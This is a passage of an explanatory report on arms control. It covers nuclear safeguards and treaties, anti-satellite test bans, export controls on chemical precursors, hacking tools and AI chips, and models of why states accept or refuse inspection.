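Several of these states wanted the nuclear powers to promise in the treaty not to attack them with nuclear weapons, but the nuclear powers refused. They later made such promises outside the treaty, mostly with exceptions, and accepted binding ones for some regions. For example, all five have promised not to use nuclear weapons against parties to the treaty that made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone.

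In 1963 Kennedy feared that as many as 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By 2026 nine did, including India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea, which announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its six bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. The treaty helped keep the number low, but so did American security guarantees, which gave countries such as Japan and West Germany less reason to build a bomb.

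The nuclear powers have kept their side of the bargain less well. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor*, an annual survey by a group that supports abolition, estimates that nuclear-armed states had 12,187 warheads at the start of 2026. That was 144 fewer than a year earlier, but only because Russia and the United States dismantled some retired ones. The number available for military use rose for the ninth year in a row, to 9,745. The survey also describes growing debate in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons, which all four have promised not to do.

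### Keeping account of fissile material

A uranium enrichment plant can make fuel for a power station or, if it enriches the uranium further, material for a bomb. The NPT allows such plants but requires states without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards, which are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons.

Inspectors audit nuclear material by taking the opening stock at a site, adding what arrived and subtracting what left, then comparing the result with what is there. In plants that handle powders or liquids, the two figures rarely match exactly, because material sticks to pipes and every measurement has some error. Inspectors therefore have to judge statistically whether the gap is too large for these causes to explain. They also use cameras, seals and samples, because a state could replace real fuel with dummy fuel or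 borrow material from another site for the day of the inspection.

The IAEA's basic unit is the "significant quantity", the approximate amount of nuclear material at which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make a nuclear explosive. The agency also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal bomb components if it had already built and tested everything else. The table combines figures from the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary with detection goals from the 2001 edition. The agency may allow longer detection intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear activity.

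| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Goal for detecting diversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Fresh highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 1–3 months | Three months |
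| Low-enriched uranium (under 20% uranium-235) | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | One year |

Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60 per cent, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). If all of it was at 60 per cent, it contained about 264.5 kilograms of uranium-235, or roughly 10.6 significant quantities of 25 kilograms each. This is consistent with a warning by the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that Iran could make as many as ten bombs. Inspectors should check such material every month, but by November 2026 they had not been able to verify it for 17 months, since Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025.

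Critics think the significant quantities are too large. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* describes an earlier proposal to cut the figures for plutonium and highly enriched uranium about eightfold. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. Moore estimates that adopting that number would require about twice as many inspections from an agency already short of money. The detection goals for metal are also loose, because a well-prepared state could finish its bomb components in ten days, possibly before the next monthly check.

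Accounting for declared material does not reveal a secret plant. Iraq, an NPT party, ran a hidden weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors visited its declared sites. In 1997 the IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. A state can also build up nuclear technology openly and then leave the NPT with three months' notice. North Korea tested its first bomb three years after it announced its withdrawal. Allowing enrichment for peaceful purposes creates this risk of breakout, a rapid move from a permitted or hidden capability to a usable weapon.

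The IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in June 2026. On 9 September it voted by 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report the case to the Security Council. Russia and China had opposed the report and can veto any action by the Council. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes Iran's ambassador as saying that the American and Israeli strikes had made safe access "materially impossible". In November, Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed under threat of further attacks. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that Iran still had not let inspectors into the bombed sites when Western governments demanded access on 19 November. Without access, the IAEA cannot say whether the uranium is buried, destroyed or somewhere else.

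### Promises not to use nuclear weapons first

Some governments have made promises similar to the no-first-use reservations under the 1925 Protocol. China promised in 1964, after its first test, never to use nuclear weapons first. India adopted the same policy after its 1998 tests, but in 2003 reserved the right to answer a major chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union made the promise in 1982, and Russia dropped it in 1993. The United States, Britain and France have never made such a promise. Pakistan also refuses to do so, because it relies on nuclear weapons to deter India's larger conventional forces.

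Nobody can verify a promise not to use nuclear weapons first, since the same missile can be used for a first strike or for retaliation. China and India long made their promises more believable by storing most warheads apart from their missiles. Norwegian People's Aid reports that both are now thought to have deployed a small number of warheads.

No-first-use came up again at the NPT's 2026 review conference. The first draft of the final document mentioned it, but the fourth did not, and language on human control over nuclear weapons disappeared as well. The conference ended without agreement after a dispute over Iran, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). It was the third in a row to fail, though the treaty remains in force for its 191 parties.

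### What the International Court of Justice decided in 1996

In December 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered on 8 July 1996 in a non-binding advisory opinion.

In its 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found, by 11 votes to 3, no comprehensive and universal ban on the threat or use of nuclear weapons as such. The Court rejected the argument that the 1925 Geneva Protocol already covered nuclear weapons, because states had understood it to apply to weapons whose main effect is to poison or asphyxiate. It also found that UN General Assembly resolutions since 1961 had not established a ban, since many states had voted against them or abstained.

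The court also considered whether the treaties on testing, possession and deployment amounted to a ban on use. It said they might foreshadow a ban but were not one themselves. States had outlawed other weapons of mass destruction through specific treaties, but had not done so for nuclear weapons.

The judges agreed unanimously that any use of nuclear weapons would have to comply with the UN Charter and international humanitarian law. They split seven to seven on whether any use could comply, and the president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, cast the deciding vote. The court held that using nuclear weapons would generally be illegal, but that it could not reach a definite conclusion about "an extreme circumstance of self-defence" in which a state's survival was at stake. Three of the seven dissenters objected because they thought nuclear weapons were illegal in all circumstances, so the tied vote understates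 support for a strict rule.

Supporters of a ban could cite the word "generally", and nuclear powers could cite the exception for survival, since they say that is what their weapons are for. The court also held unanimously that states must pursue and conclude negotiations on nuclear disarmament, but it set no deadline.

### The test ban treaty of 1996

Two months later the General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its parties promise not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion", according to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026). The ban covers underground tests and applies equally to states with and without nuclear weapons. It doesn't prohibit designing or building warheads, simulating explosions on computers, or running experiments that stop short of a self-sustaining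 nuclear reaction.

The test ban hinders some weapons more than others. A country can build a simple bomb without a full test, as the United States did with the uranium bomb it dropped on Hiroshima. A new hydrogen bomb small enough for a missile is much harder to develop without tests, so the treaty favours countries that already have data from hundreds of past tests. India objected to this advantage and demanded a timetable for disarmament.

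India's opposition blocked consensus on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty at the Conference on Disarmament in August 1996. Supporters then took the treaty to the General Assembly, where they could adopt it by vote (Peace and Health Blog, *30 years later*, 2026). But it cannot enter into force until 44 listed states, including India, have ratified it.

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states that must ratify it before it can enter into force. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel have signed but not ratified, and India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. The US Senate rejected the treaty in 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Russia ratified it in 2000 but revoked its ratification in 2023, citing the American failure to ratify, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear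 weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026) reports 179 ratifications.

Even so, testing has almost stopped. Countries have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades. The treaty's worldwide monitoring network is already operating. It measures vibrations in the ground, sea and air and samples the air for radioactive particles, and it detected all six North Korean tests. It might miss a very small explosion, and on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty takes effect. When President Trump accused Russia and China of secret testing in late 2025, both denied it, and inspectors could not visit to check. The United States and Russia also threatened to resume testing that year, but Norwegian People's Aid found that no country carried out an explosive test in 2025.

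### The prohibition treaty of 2017

States that had lost patience with the nuclear powers negotiated the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons without them. They adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. It bans parties from developing, testing, producing, possessing, transferring, using or threatening to use nuclear weapons, and from letting another country station them on their territory. A nuclear-armed state may join before destroying its weapons, but it must take them off alert immediately and follow a plan with deadlines for destroying them.

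At the end of 2025 the treaty had 74 parties, and another 25 states had signed but not ratified it. The nuclear-armed states and most of their allies reject it because it conflicts with nuclear deterrence, the threat of retaliation they rely on for their security. Nearly all of the treaty's parties had already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT, so for them it mainly adds bans on using nuclear weapons, threatening to use them and hosting another state's.

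The treaty's first review conference ended in New York on 4 December 2026. In a joint declaration, the parties attacked "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", according to *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They also agreed to set up a mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing but postponed a decision on a trust fund to pay for it, according to Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026).

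### Anti-satellite tests

The 1963 test ban gave satellites some protection by outlawing nuclear explosions in space. A year earlier, an American test there had disabled several satellites. The ban did not cover missiles that destroy a satellite by hitting it. A collision at orbital speed breaks the target into fragments that can damage other spacecraft for decades. China's 2007 test of such a missile created more than 3,500 trackable pieces, and over 2,500 were still in orbit 18 years later, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*.

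In 2008, China and Russia proposed a treaty to ban placing weapons in outer space. The United States opposed it, partly because the treaty had no means of verification and would have allowed ground-based missiles, but for years offered no alternative. The Stimson Center's *Shifting Out of Neutral* describes how the United States and its allies later stopped arguing about which objects count as space weapons and began proposing rules for behaviour.

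In April 2022, five months after a Russian test forced the crew of the International Space Station to take shelter, the United States promised not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, which fly from the ground, a ship or an aircraft straight to their target without entering orbit. That December the General Assembly encouraged all states to do the same, by 155 votes to 9 with 9 abstentions. China and Russia voted against and India abstained, SpaceNews (2023) reports.

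A ban on possessing anti-satellite weapons would be difficult to define because systems built for other purposes can also destroy satellites. In 2008 the United States modified the software of a missile-defence interceptor and used it to destroy a failing satellite. A satellite that can approach another to repair or refuel it could also ram it. Inspectors would have to study guidance systems that armed forces keep secret, and even then the same machine could have both purposes.

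A destructive test is easier to define because it requires a launch, a collision and a broken satellite. Early-warning satellites can detect the launch, and several countries and companies track the debris with radars and telescopes. The State Department therefore called the American promise "verifiable and attributable by many parties" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban*, 2022). That article counted 16 destructive tests since 1968, which produced more than 6,300 pieces of debris.

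The promise still allows a lot of weapons development. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) points out that a state could still test its missiles against simulated targets. A state could also practise much of the same technique by intercepting ballistic missiles. The United States gave up little, since it depends heavily on satellites and had announced no plan since the Cold War to field a dedicated weapon of this type.

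By 2025, 37 other countries had made the same commitment. China, Russia and India, the only other countries to have destroyed satellites in tests, had not. The commitment is voluntary and covers only tests, so it would not stop a government from shooting down an enemy's satellite in a war.

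## Restricting trade first: chemical precursors, hacking tools and AI chips

A state can stop its companies from selling the ingredients of a weapon without giving up the weapon itself, and it doesn't need the buyer's agreement. Trade controls are therefore quicker to set up than treaties. Several governments began licensing exports of chemical precursors in 1984, nine years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC). Governments have since put similar controls on hacking tools and AI chips, though no treaty bans owning them.

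### How an export control works

Most export controls start with a shared list. Officials from several supplier countries agree on which goods, software and technical knowledge are sensitive, and each government writes the list into its own law. According to the WTO, shared lists are a way to keep buyers from exploiting differences between national rules.

A company must apply for a licence to sell a listed item abroad. Suppose a chemical firm receives an order for 50 tonnes of thiodiglycol from a textile company it has never dealt with. Officials would check whether the buyer exists, whether a company of that size needs so much for dyeing, and whether its owners have links to an army. They may ask for an end-user certificate, in which the buyer states the purpose and promises not to resell. They can then approve the sale, approve it with conditions or refuse it.

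A list can't cover everything a weapons programme might buy, so many governments add a catch-all rule. Under this rule, exporters need a licence even for an unlisted item if they know, or officials have warned them, that it is for weapons. Like the general purpose criterion, the rule depends on intended purpose, but exporters have to judge someone else's purpose, often from little more than an order form.

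### The Australia Group

In 1984 UN investigators confirmed that Iraq was using poison gas, and there was clear evidence that Iraq had bought much of the material from chemical companies abroad. That April several governments began to require licences for some precursors, according to the Australia Group's *Background Paper*. Their rules differed, and buyers were soon trying to get around them. Australia proposed a meeting to align the rules, which 15 countries and the European Commission attended in Brussels in June 1985.

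The Australia Group has since grown to 42 countries and the European Union. It began to cover biological weapons in the early 1990s, and its lists now include factory equipment as well as chemicals and microbes. It has no treaty, and its members have no legal obligations to one another. The Arms Control Association's *The Australia Group at a Glance* explains that members are expected to refuse a licence when they suspect that a listed item might go into a chemical or biological weapons programme, and can otherwise let the sale go ahead.

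Licensing avoided two problems that had defeated the export ban proposed in 1925. Officials could examine each order instead of sorting all chemicals into military and commercial ones, and the importing countries had no vote on the controls. A ban on using gas was already in force, so the members could also present their controls as a way of enforcing it.

The group says that nobody can be certain what effect its controls had, but that they cut off some suppliers, pushed some programmes into less efficient ways of making chemical weapons and may have deterred other governments from starting programmes. The controls didn't stop Iraq, which kept getting thiodiglycol from Frans van Anraat, a Dutch trader, through a chain of companies until 1988, the year of the attack on Halabja. In 2005, a Dutch court convicted van Anraat of complicity in war crimes.

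### The complaint against supplier clubs

Countries outside the group, including Iran, have long complained that it protects the advantage of states that already have the technology. They had a good case in the 1980s, because the group did not require its members to disarm. The United States, a founding member, started making new nerve-gas munitions in 1987 while it was restricting other countries' access to precursors.

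The CWC weakened that version of the complaint, because it obliged every member of the group to destroy any chemical weapons it had. The critics then turned to Article XI of the convention, which bars parties from maintaining restrictions among themselves that are incompatible with their obligations under it and that impede peaceful trade in chemicals. They argued that a country that accepts inspections shouldn't also have to satisfy a private club. In 1992 the group's members had promised to review their controls with the aim of lifting them for parties that fully complied with the convention, but the controls are still in place.

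The Australia Group replies that its members license exports rather than ban them, and refuse a sale only when they have a particular concern. It adds that the convention forbids parties to help anyone acquire chemical weapons, and a government can hardly keep that promise without checking exports. This is a convincing argument for licences, and Syria's hidden arsenal showed that belonging to the convention doesn't prove compliance. It is a less convincing argument for letting suppliers decide among themselves which buyers are suspect. India criticised such groups for decades but joined this one in 2018.

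### The 2013 controls on hacking tools

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and related dual-use technology, roughly as the Australia Group does for chemicals. Its members include the United States, Russia and nearly all European Union countries, but not China. The members update its control lists by consensus each December, and each applies them through its own law.

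During the Arab Spring of 2011, activists found that Western companies had sold surveillance software to governments that were arresting and torturing dissidents. Hinck (2018), in *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools*, describes how Britain and France persuaded the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to add two kinds of product to its control list in 2013. The first was equipment for large-scale monitoring of internet traffic. The second was products involving "intrusion software", and its addition led to years of argument.

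Under the Wassenaar definition, intrusion software evades a device's monitoring tools or defeats its protections. It must also either extract or change data, or alter the "standard execution path" of a program so that it carries out instructions from outside. The members controlled the systems for creating, delivering, operating or communicating with this software, and the technology for developing it. They meant to cover products like the one the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces, which let an officer infect a suspect's phone and read what was on it. They didn't control the intrusion software itself, because researchers need to exchange samples of malicious code to defend against it.

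Security researchers objected that the definition also covered much of their own work. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014), in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items Put Security ...*, gave the example of Detours, a Microsoft library that intercepts and redirects a program's instructions. Engineers use it to find bugs and repair running programs, but it fits the definitions of both intrusion software and the tools for making it. So do programs that automatically generate attacks on software to find which of its flaws most urgently need fixing.

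In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy*, Bratus (2015) traced the problem to the word "standard". The negotiators had wanted a technical test that didn't depend on anyone's intentions. But a program's only standard way of running is the one its programmers had in mind, and nobody can reliably work that out from the code. A security patch, like a hacking tool, makes a program follow new instructions from outside. The CWC avoids this problem with its general purpose criterion.

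Bratus and colleagues proposed instead to control software that sends data out of a device without the permission of the data's creator or the device's user. That behavior is closer to what spies do, and controlling it would have left most research tools unrestricted. The proposal would not have covered software built only to destroy data, but the 2013 controls were a response to surveillance.

### How the United States tried to apply them

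The American draft made the researchers' fears look reasonable. *Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, which the Commerce Department published in the Federal Register in May 2015, proposed requiring a licence for every destination except Canada. The proposal covered commercial products for penetration testing, in which a company hires people to break into its own network to find weak points. It also treated unpublished research on software flaws as controlled technology. Officials would normally refuse a licence for anything that could exploit a "zero-day", a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, and they could demand to see the source code.

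Large security companies, independent researchers and digital-rights groups all opposed the draft, and the department withdrew it. In December 2016 American negotiators failed to win the unanimous agreement needed to narrow the Wassenaar text, but they succeeded a year later. According to Hinck, the new text covers software designed for the "command and control" of intrusion software, instead of anything that operates or communicates with it. It exempts updates that a system's owner has authorised. The controls on technology no longer apply when people share it to report a vulnerability or respond to an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who advised the American delegation, wrote in The Hill that the aim was to avoid disrupting the defence of the internet.

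The United States finally applied the revised controls in March 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022), guidance from the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, shows how much the controls had come to depend on who the buyer is. Banks, hospitals and insurers in most countries can receive the listed tools without a licence, but government agencies in a long list of countries generally cannot. The exemption also does not apply if the exporter has reason to know that somebody will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

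These checks depend on what the exporting government wants. Israel is outside the arrangement but copies its lists into national law. Its defence ministry licensed the sale of Pegasus, a program for taking over phones made by the Israeli company NSO Group, and several governments used it to spy on journalists and political opponents. The licensing system worked as Israel intended, yet the tool still reached the kind of customer that had prompted the 2013 controls.

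### Norms on state hacking

The United Nations has focused on how states use hacking tools. Twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms in a UN report (United Nations, 2015). For example, states should not intentionally damage another country's critical infrastructure in breach of international law, or knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful cyber operations. The governments also agreed that states should try to prevent the spread of malicious tools, but not that states should stop developing their own.

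A limit on development would have been very hard to check. A government laboratory that discovers a flaw in a common operating system can report it for repair or save it for an attack, and the discovery looks the same either way. Satellites also can't photograph code. A limit on use is usually easier to check, but that advantage is smaller for hacking tools, because an attack that everyone can see may have no obvious author. According to the United Nations report, tracing an operation to a state's territory or networks may not be enough to attribute it to that state.

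In December 2015, five months after the report appeared, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States indicted six Russian military intelligence officers in 2020 over this and other attacks, but Russia denied responsibility. Ukraine could cite the voluntary norm but had no procedure for enforcing it.

In July 2025 a UN working group open to all states agreed by consensus to create a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism. Digital Watch's *Agenda item 5* (2025) records that several governments regretted the removal of a separate section on international law. Russia rejected the "automatic and unconditional application" of existing law to cyberspace and wanted a new convention. Commercial hacking tools were among the main concerns at the forum's first full meeting in July 2026, according to *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International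 Security* (2026), a summary by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

In February 2024 Britain and France launched a separate effort, the Pall Mall Process, which brings together governments, technology companies and campaigners to discuss the market in commercial hacking tools. It leaves room for police and intelligence services to buy them for legitimate reasons. In April 2025 more than 20 governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice that includes limits on their own use of the tools, such as legal oversight, and measures on the market, such as export controls and more careful purchasing. Israel was not among the original supporters. The code may change how its supporters buy hacking tools, but vendors can still sell to everyone else.

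### What the American chip controls restrict

Advanced AI chips are easier to control than code because they are physical objects that only a few companies can design or make. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to export the most powerful chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia, the leading designer, responded with the H800, a slower version for the Chinese market. In 2023 the government changed the technical limits to cover that chip too. The new rule also introduced a worldwide licence requirement based on where the buying company has its headquarters, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*.

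The controls have been both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system that would also have covered the weights of some AI models, the numbers a model learns in training. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. In January 2026 it relaxed its policy on exporting certain chips to China, including Nvidia's H200. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), applications to export these chips had faced a presumption of refusal but are now reviewed case by case, on conditions that include testing in the United States and checks on customers.

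### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

A Chinese company can use a chip without owning it, by renting time on one in Malaysia and training a model over the internet. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. A data centre that takes on such customers after receiving the chips also needs a licence.

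Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), a law firm's guide, puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is roughly the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H200 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a score of about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of these chips. Data centres that work together as one system count as one, so a customer can't stay under the limit by spreading a job across several buildings.

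Centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which products or videos to show people, because the department does not consider them the same threat. This exemption makes the control depend again on what the chips are used for. The chips that rank videos can also train a language model, so somebody has to find out what a tenant is running.

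The rule also requires licences for shipments to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, where the department sees a high risk that chips will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the required reports are filed. The rule formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule, including its controls on model weights.

### Effect and evasion

In December 2024 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with leading American ones. It reported training V3 on 2,048 H800s, the chips that Nvidia had adapted to the first set of limits. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said earlier that year that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. The controls evidently made computing power scarcer for Chinese developers, but they didn't prevent a well-run company from building a strong model.

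Smuggling makes the effect harder to measure. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Even 10,000 chips would be enough for several large training runs like DeepSeek's.

Other buyers may have used gaps in the rules. Quartz (2026) reported on a dispute over whether Chinese companies had obtained Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips without licences, through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia. The gap appeared after the US government stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) said in guidance that an older licence requirement still applied to Chinese-owned companies, wherever they were.

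### One country's policy

The chip controls are American law. Allies have cooperated on parts of the policy. For example, the Netherlands and Japan restricted exports of chip-making machines in 2023 after American pressure. But the limits on AI chips are not on the Wassenaar list, and adding them would require the consent of every member, including Russia. The United States can act without that consent because it claims authority over chips made abroad with American technology.

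Unlike the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which was a bargain between its parties, the chip controls involve no commitments by China and give it nothing in return. They do not limit what the American armed forces may do with AI, or what military systems China may build with the chips it has. A Chinese company that rents chips in Malaysia may help somebody break American law, but that does not put China in breach of any agreement.

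The United States can also loosen the controls at any time, as it did in January 2026. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened to respond if Washington acted unilaterally on remote access. Third countries haven't agreed to the policy either, although it depends partly on their help. The Bureau of Industry and Security warns that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on the chips they buy.

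## Why the orders differ, and whether use bans lead to wider ones

States began with use when they banned poison gas, with testing and possession when they restricted nuclear weapons, and with trade when they tried to control AI chips. The order depends largely on how easily other states can detect a violation, how much civilian activity the ban would restrict, and whether a state that complies can still retaliate against one that cheats.

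Gas suited a ban on use because an attack left victims, a promise not to attack didn't affect the dye trade, and each army could keep its shells in case the enemy broke its word. Nuclear weapons were different because NATO relied on the threat to use them first. Tests and the spread of the weapons were easier to restrict, since governments could detect explosions in the atmosphere from abroad and inspectors had a fairly small civilian industry to check. Export controls catch a lot of civilian trade, but a supplier can impose them without giving up any weapon of its own.

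### What else inspectors would see

A state can make a hidden activity visible by admitting inspectors. States seldom agree to this, even though a deal to stop arming would save both sides money. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle is that inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. Someone who checks that a base holds no banned missiles may also find out how to attack the base. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but inspectors with enough access could remove that fear.

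In their mathematical model, one state might arm and another watches it. In each period, a secret attempt to arm succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state detects it with probability τ. Cheating doesn't pay if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

Here S is the largest reward the watching state can offer for complying, G is what the cheat gains from the new weapon compared with being punished, and k is the cost of the attempt. The discount factor, δ, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much a gain in the next period counts compared with the same gain now.

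A side that cheats loses the reward if its attempt succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes obvious, or if the attempt fails and the other side notices. If an attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, raising the chance that a failed attempt is detected from 0.2 to 0.8 raises the chance of losing the reward from 0.28 to 0.82.

Better monitoring makes cheating less attractive, but it may also help the monitoring state win a war. If it helps enough, that state would gain more by attacking than by keeping the deal, so the other state refuses inspections. For some weapons, any monitoring thorough enough to deter cheating would also reveal too much for the inspected state to be safe. In this model, if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat.

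Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the arms talks between the world wars. The great powers limited battleships without inspections, because spies and reporters could see a large ship during the years it took to build. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors, since factories could switch quickly from civilian to military aircraft. Britain refused to admit them, partly to hide its shortage of war materials. The First Lord of the Admiralty worried in 1933 about revealing this "bareness of the cupboard".

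Inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War posed a similar problem because they could put Saddam Hussein himself in danger. The United States was trying to overthrow him, and the CIA had placed agents in the UN inspection teams. The office that hid Iraq's weapons programmes also organised his personal security, so inspectors couldn't investigate the weapons without learning how to reach him. Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct visits to sensitive sites. American officials took this as evidence that Iraq still had something to hide, and the United States invaded in 2003.

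Better inspection methods can sometimes reduce the danger of exposing secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed that American and Soviet inspectors check for medium-range missiles at any time and in any place, but later decided that this would expose too many of its secrets. The 1987 treaty banning the missiles allowed narrower inspections. At one production plant, a sensor could show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

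According to Coe and Vaynman, the arms races in these cases account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. That is a measure of how much was at stake, but better inspections might have prevented only part of the spending, since the United States and the Soviet Union, for instance, had many other reasons to keep building weapons.

### Telling weapons from civilian goods

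Political scientists have since described dual-use technology with two variables. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military activity from civilian activity. A battleship is easy to tell from a cargo ship, but a military drone may look just like a commercial one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Aircraft have many uses in both, while nuclear technology has a few specialised uses.

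A treaty needs more inspection when a technology's military uses are hard to tell apart from its civilian ones. Each inspection is more dangerous when the technology has many uses, because an inspector checking one weapon can learn about many others. Agreements should therefore be hardest to reach when both conditions hold and easiest when neither does.

The researchers tested this on 24 military technologies, dividing some into periods because a technology can change over time. They found almost no agreements on cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, or space technology since about 1970, all of which are hard to recognise and widely used. The exception was the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspectors.

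Nuclear weapons work is also hard to recognise, but inspectors at a nuclear plant learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft, so states could accept inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Chemical weapons had a small role in most armies, although the chemical industry supplies much of the economy. The researchers argue that negotiators in 1925 reduced the need for inspection by banning only battlefield use, which is the easiest activity to observe.

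Satellites show how a technology can become harder to control. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed limits on anti-satellite weapons several times between 1978 and 1989 without success. Soviet negotiators wanted to count the American Space Shuttle as a weapon because they feared it could attack their satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban and that inspections could expose sensitive information about American forces.

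Explanations differ on why the superpowers managed to limit long-range missiles in 1972 after failing in 1964. Coe and Vaynman credit better spy satellites. The research on dual-use technology gives more weight to changes in the rockets. By the early 1970s, armies kept missiles in underground silos, while larger rockets for space missions stood on open launch pads surrounded by equipment. The two explanations are compatible, because this difference between missiles and space rockets would have been much less useful without satellites that could detect it.

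The two variables explain the order of bans better than the fact that a technology is "dual-use". But the researchers had to sort complicated technologies into high and low categories. They also counted the BWC, the main exception to their theory, as support for it because the treaty is so hard to verify, which makes the theory difficult to disprove. They suggest regulating behaviour where inspecting equipment is impractical, but acknowledge that other states could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done.

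### Retaliation and a simple game

Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, argue that fear of reprisal restrains armies in wartime more than international condemnation does. During the First World War, for example, Germany withdrew a saw-toothed bayonet after reports that British and French troops were torturing and killing soldiers they caught with it. No treaty specifically banned the weapon.

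A use ban leaves this kind of threat in place. The Carnegie Endowment pointed out in 2010 that a ban on using nuclear weapons would in practice be a no-first-use promise while some states still had them. A possession ban slows retaliation. According to the National Academies' *The Future of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Policy* (1997), banning possession would extend the time needed to restore a nuclear force from hours or days to months or years.

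A repeated game with invented numbers illustrates why the delay matters. In each round, two states choose whether to use a banned weapon. If neither uses it, each gets 3 points. If only one does, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets 1. Each state holds back until the other uses the weapon, then uses it in every later round.

With a discount factor of δ, permanent restraint is worth 3/(1 − δ). If the victim can retaliate in the next round, an attacker gets 5 points once and 1 point in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Restraint is at least as good as attacking if

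3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

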